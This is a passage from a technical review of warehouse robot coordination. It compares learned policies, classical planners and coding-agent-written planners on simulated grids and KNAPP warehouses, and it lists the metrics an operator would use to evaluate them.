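The learned method still ranks first on both floors, but it leads the next-best method by only 6% on one and 4% on the other. On the Symbotic floor, RH-PBS gets within 74 tasks of the learned method with 20 fewer robots, so an operator who has to buy the robots might well prefer RH-PBS.

#### Whose seconds?

Each method had a budget of one second of processor time per plan. The learned method's reported solve time was between 0.65 and 0.99 seconds, including the GPU time its network needs. But the other methods used only a processor, so the methods were not compared on equal hardware.

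The paper uses "CPU time" for the budget and "CPU wall time" for the measured result. These differ if a planner uses several cores, since eight cores working for one second use eight seconds of CPU time. This could matter for WPPL, which had 32 virtual processors in the competition. Anyone repeating the comparison would need to know how many cores each planner could use.

In a test with 200 orders per plan, the network generated the orders in just over 32 milliseconds, and the planner then took about nine seconds to evaluate them one after another. Evaluating them in parallel could make the method much faster. Zheng and colleagues also tried time budgets from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds with 100 robots, and they describe their method as competitive across this range but not always the best.

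The study left out purely learned policies such as Follower because these had not consistently beaten planners like RHCR. It therefore supports adding learning to a planner but doesn't show that a learned policy can work without one.

### Policies written as code

Language models can now write both planners and policies. Eder and colleagues' coding agent wrote a planner that beat two leading entries from the 2024 League by 7% to 35%, but the agent started with an implementation of PIBT, parts of WPPL, and task-assignment routines from other contestants.

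On the most crowded map, the planner's total rose from 54 tasks to about 2,400 when waiting robots began to turn towards their next move in advance. Comparing more plans in each step raised it to about 3,000, and simulating the next few steps before choosing a move raised it above 4,000. On the less crowded maps, the planner instead searches for better paths for groups of robots.

The planner's throughput on a newly generated map was within 3.9% of its result on the competition map, but only after retuning. The researchers found the code hard to maintain because the agent had kept adding special-case rules that depended on each other. An engineer can read such a planner, which is an advantage over a neural network, but may still struggle to change it safely.

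#### Programs in place of trained policies

A coding agent can also write separate policies for agents that see only part of the environment, which allows a more direct comparison with MARL. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), Codex read a simulator's source code, wrote a policy, tested it and revised it. The finished program received the same observations as a trained policy and didn't call a language model while it ran.

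The programs beat standard reinforcement learning on 15 of 16 tasks, including seven of the eight multi-agent ones. In four StarCraft battles, they won 96% of the time on average, compared with 43% for QMIX. They also needed far fewer simulator steps. In one battle, the coding agent reached an 80% win rate after about 19,000 steps, while QMIX took 1.6 million. These counts exclude the language model's computation, so they don't show which approach needs less computation overall.

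Even without the source code, the programs won 92% of the StarCraft battles. But they could be fragile. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the units' sight range from 9 to 5 in a battle of eight against nine, the program's win rate fell from 85% to 4%, and revising it once without further practice didn't help. QMIX won about 95% at both ranges.

The multi-agent tasks were StarCraft battles and games with moving particles, so the study doesn't show how such programs would do in LBF or RWARE. Both simulators' source code is public, so researchers could test this. Anyone who proposes a new MARL method for RWARE should now compare it with both a written program and a planner.

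### From a grid to a warehouse floor

All the comparisons so far were run in simulation, nearly all of them on grids. Tang and colleagues' grid is based on an existing warehouse floor, but its robots still move one cell at a time. Moving a policy from that grid to a real floor requires several additions.

A comparison with physical warehouses first requires a model of how the vehicles move and brake. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (2026) adapts the planners PIBT and LaCAM to automated guided vehicles by planning several steps at once and keeping a stopping path for each vehicle. If a higher-priority vehicle needs space on another's stopping path, the planner must find a new path for the second vehicle before committing to the first one's. On an ordinary grid, it would only have to check the next cell.

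When robots fall behind, a controller has to keep the plan safe. In the corridor, robot 2 should enter only after robot 1 has confirmed that it has left, even if that is two seconds late. The order of the robots then stays the same while the timing changes. SMART, a simulator from 2025, lets researchers run pathfinding plans this way with simulated robot physics and thousands of robots. Its results still come from simulation, but they include delays that a grid leaves out.

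Running a warehouse also means deciding which robot gets which order. In the League problems that Eder and colleagues used, the program assigns the tasks. No rule requires it to serve old tasks first, so it can raise throughput by leaving inconvenient ones open, as in RWARE.

Human workers are harder to include because they vary in speed, take breaks and choose their own routes. Krnjaic and colleagues trained robots and pickers together and achieved higher pick rates than several rules used in industry. But the pickers were simulated and followed the program's instructions, so the study doesn't show how real workers would respond.

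A robot has to stop when its sensors detect a person in its way, whatever action the planner or policy has selected. If a policy was trained without such stops, the other robots it controls may keep driving into the blocked aisle.

### Six simulated warehouses

Eder and colleagues' second experiment, conducted with the warehouse-automation company KNAPP, is the most realistic comparison among these studies. Their simulator reproduces six of the company's warehouses, with irregular lanes and robots that accelerate, turn, dock and ride up to storage locations. The robots start and finish their movements at different times, and the simulator checks for collisions using their full three-dimensional shape. Some of the authors work for KNAPP, so they could use the company's own control system as the baseline.

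| Warehouse | Robots | KNAPP's system, orders per hour | Coding agent's planner, orders per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KNAPP's system tuned) | 65 | 488 ± 52 | 775 ± 25 |
| 2 | 17 | 127 ± 50 | 279 ± 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 18 ± 15 | 135 ± 6 |
| 4 | 19 | 80 ± 25 | 269 ± 9 |
| 5 | 13 | 28 ± 7 | 191 ± 8 |
| 6 | 32 | 257 ± 23 | 305 ± 13 |

The 58.9% gain in warehouse 1 is the most meaningful result because KNAPP had tuned its system only for that warehouse. The system's low scores elsewhere mainly show how much it depends on tuning. The new planner used the same settings in all six warehouses, which would save an operator work.

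The planner selects a set of places and connections, called the core graph. Its safety rule allows a movement only if it causes no collision and all robots can still return to separate places on this graph. As long as there are more places than robots, any robot can then reach any place by moving others into the gaps, as in a sliding puzzle. If the oldest goal stays open for too long, the planner stops normal traffic, brings all robots back to the core graph and takes the delayed robot to its goal.

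Eder and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the planner never causes a collision and completes every accepted goal in finite time, unless the dispatcher withdraws or replaces the goal. None of the learned policies above comes with such a guarantee. Orders can still be late, because a finite time can be long and an order may wait before a robot accepts it. The recovery procedure also requires every robot to be able to move, so a robot that breaks down in an aisle would have to be handled another way.

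The first version followed the rule so strictly that robots moved almost one at a time and completed almost no orders. The agent raised this to about 350 orders per hour by letting robots move together when they could still get back. It then stabilized the planner's decisions about which robots may enter a lane, which prevented stop-and-go traffic and fleet-wide freezes and raised the rate to about 440. Progress then stalled because robots took long detours around lanes that would soon be free. After the researchers switched to newer language models, the agent solved this problem and the planner reached 775 orders per hour. The work took 178 hours and cost about $4,800.

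About 1,800 orders per hour arrived in the simulation, more than twice as many as the planner could handle. In warehouse 1, the robots completed about 1,550 of the roughly 3,600 orders that arrived over two hours. The test therefore measures the capacity of an overloaded warehouse. Measuring how long customers wait on a normal day would require repeating the test with fewer orders.

### Physical robots and operating warehouses

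JaxRobotarium, released in 2025, lets researchers test learned policies on physical robots. It connects a fast simulator to the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory where researchers can run programs on small wheeled robots over the internet. The developers trained policies for several multi-robot tasks in simulation and then ran them on the real robots. These laboratory tests show that policies can cope with real motors and imperfect movement in a small arena, but the robots carry no heavy loads and don't share the floor with workers.

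Evidence from operating warehouses is much harder to get, because companies rarely publish it. In mid-2025, when Amazon had about a million robots, it announced a set of models called DeepFleet and said they would make the fleet's travel 10% more efficient. The announcement didn't explain how Amazon got this figure. Amazon's research paper on DeepFleet uses movement data from the company's warehouses and evaluates how well the models predict what robots will do next. Better predictions could help a planner avoid congestion, but prediction accuracy doesn't measure how many orders are delivered.

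### What an operator would measure

An operator who wants to replace a planner with a learned policy, or one planner with another, needs to know more than throughput.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Orders per hour | Complete customer orders, including all their items, divided by operating hours |
| Lateness | Share of orders that miss their deadline, and how late the worst 5% are |
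| Blocked time | Share of robot-hours spent waiting for another robot, a person or a busy station |
| Recovery from faults | Time from a breakdown until output is back to normal, and orders lost in between |
| Safety incidents | Collisions, near misses and emergency stops per 1,000 robot-hours |

Two systems can have similar average waiting times even if one delivers many more orders late. Suppose each completes 600 orders per hour. One takes 10 minutes for every order. The other takes 5 minutes for 95% of orders and two hours for the rest, an average of 10.75 minutes. With the second system, 30 orders per hour would miss a lorry that leaves an hour after they come in.

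Reports of blocked time need to include its causes as well as the total. If robots mostly wait at stations, a better route planner will hardly help, and the operator may need another worker there. To measure recovery, the operator can deliberately stop one robot in a busy aisle and repeat the test at different times of day.

Demand changes from day to day, so comparing this month's output with last month's would be unreliable. Alternating between the two systems each shift, and comparing shifts with similar orders, would be better.

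Safety takes the longest to establish, because serious incidents should be rare. The tests in KNAPP's largest simulated warehouse, eight two-hour trials with 65 robots, add up to 1,040 robot-hours. If a real fleet worked that long without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about three per 1,040 robot-hours, at 95% confidence. For 65 robots working 16 hours a day, that would mean about three incidents a day.
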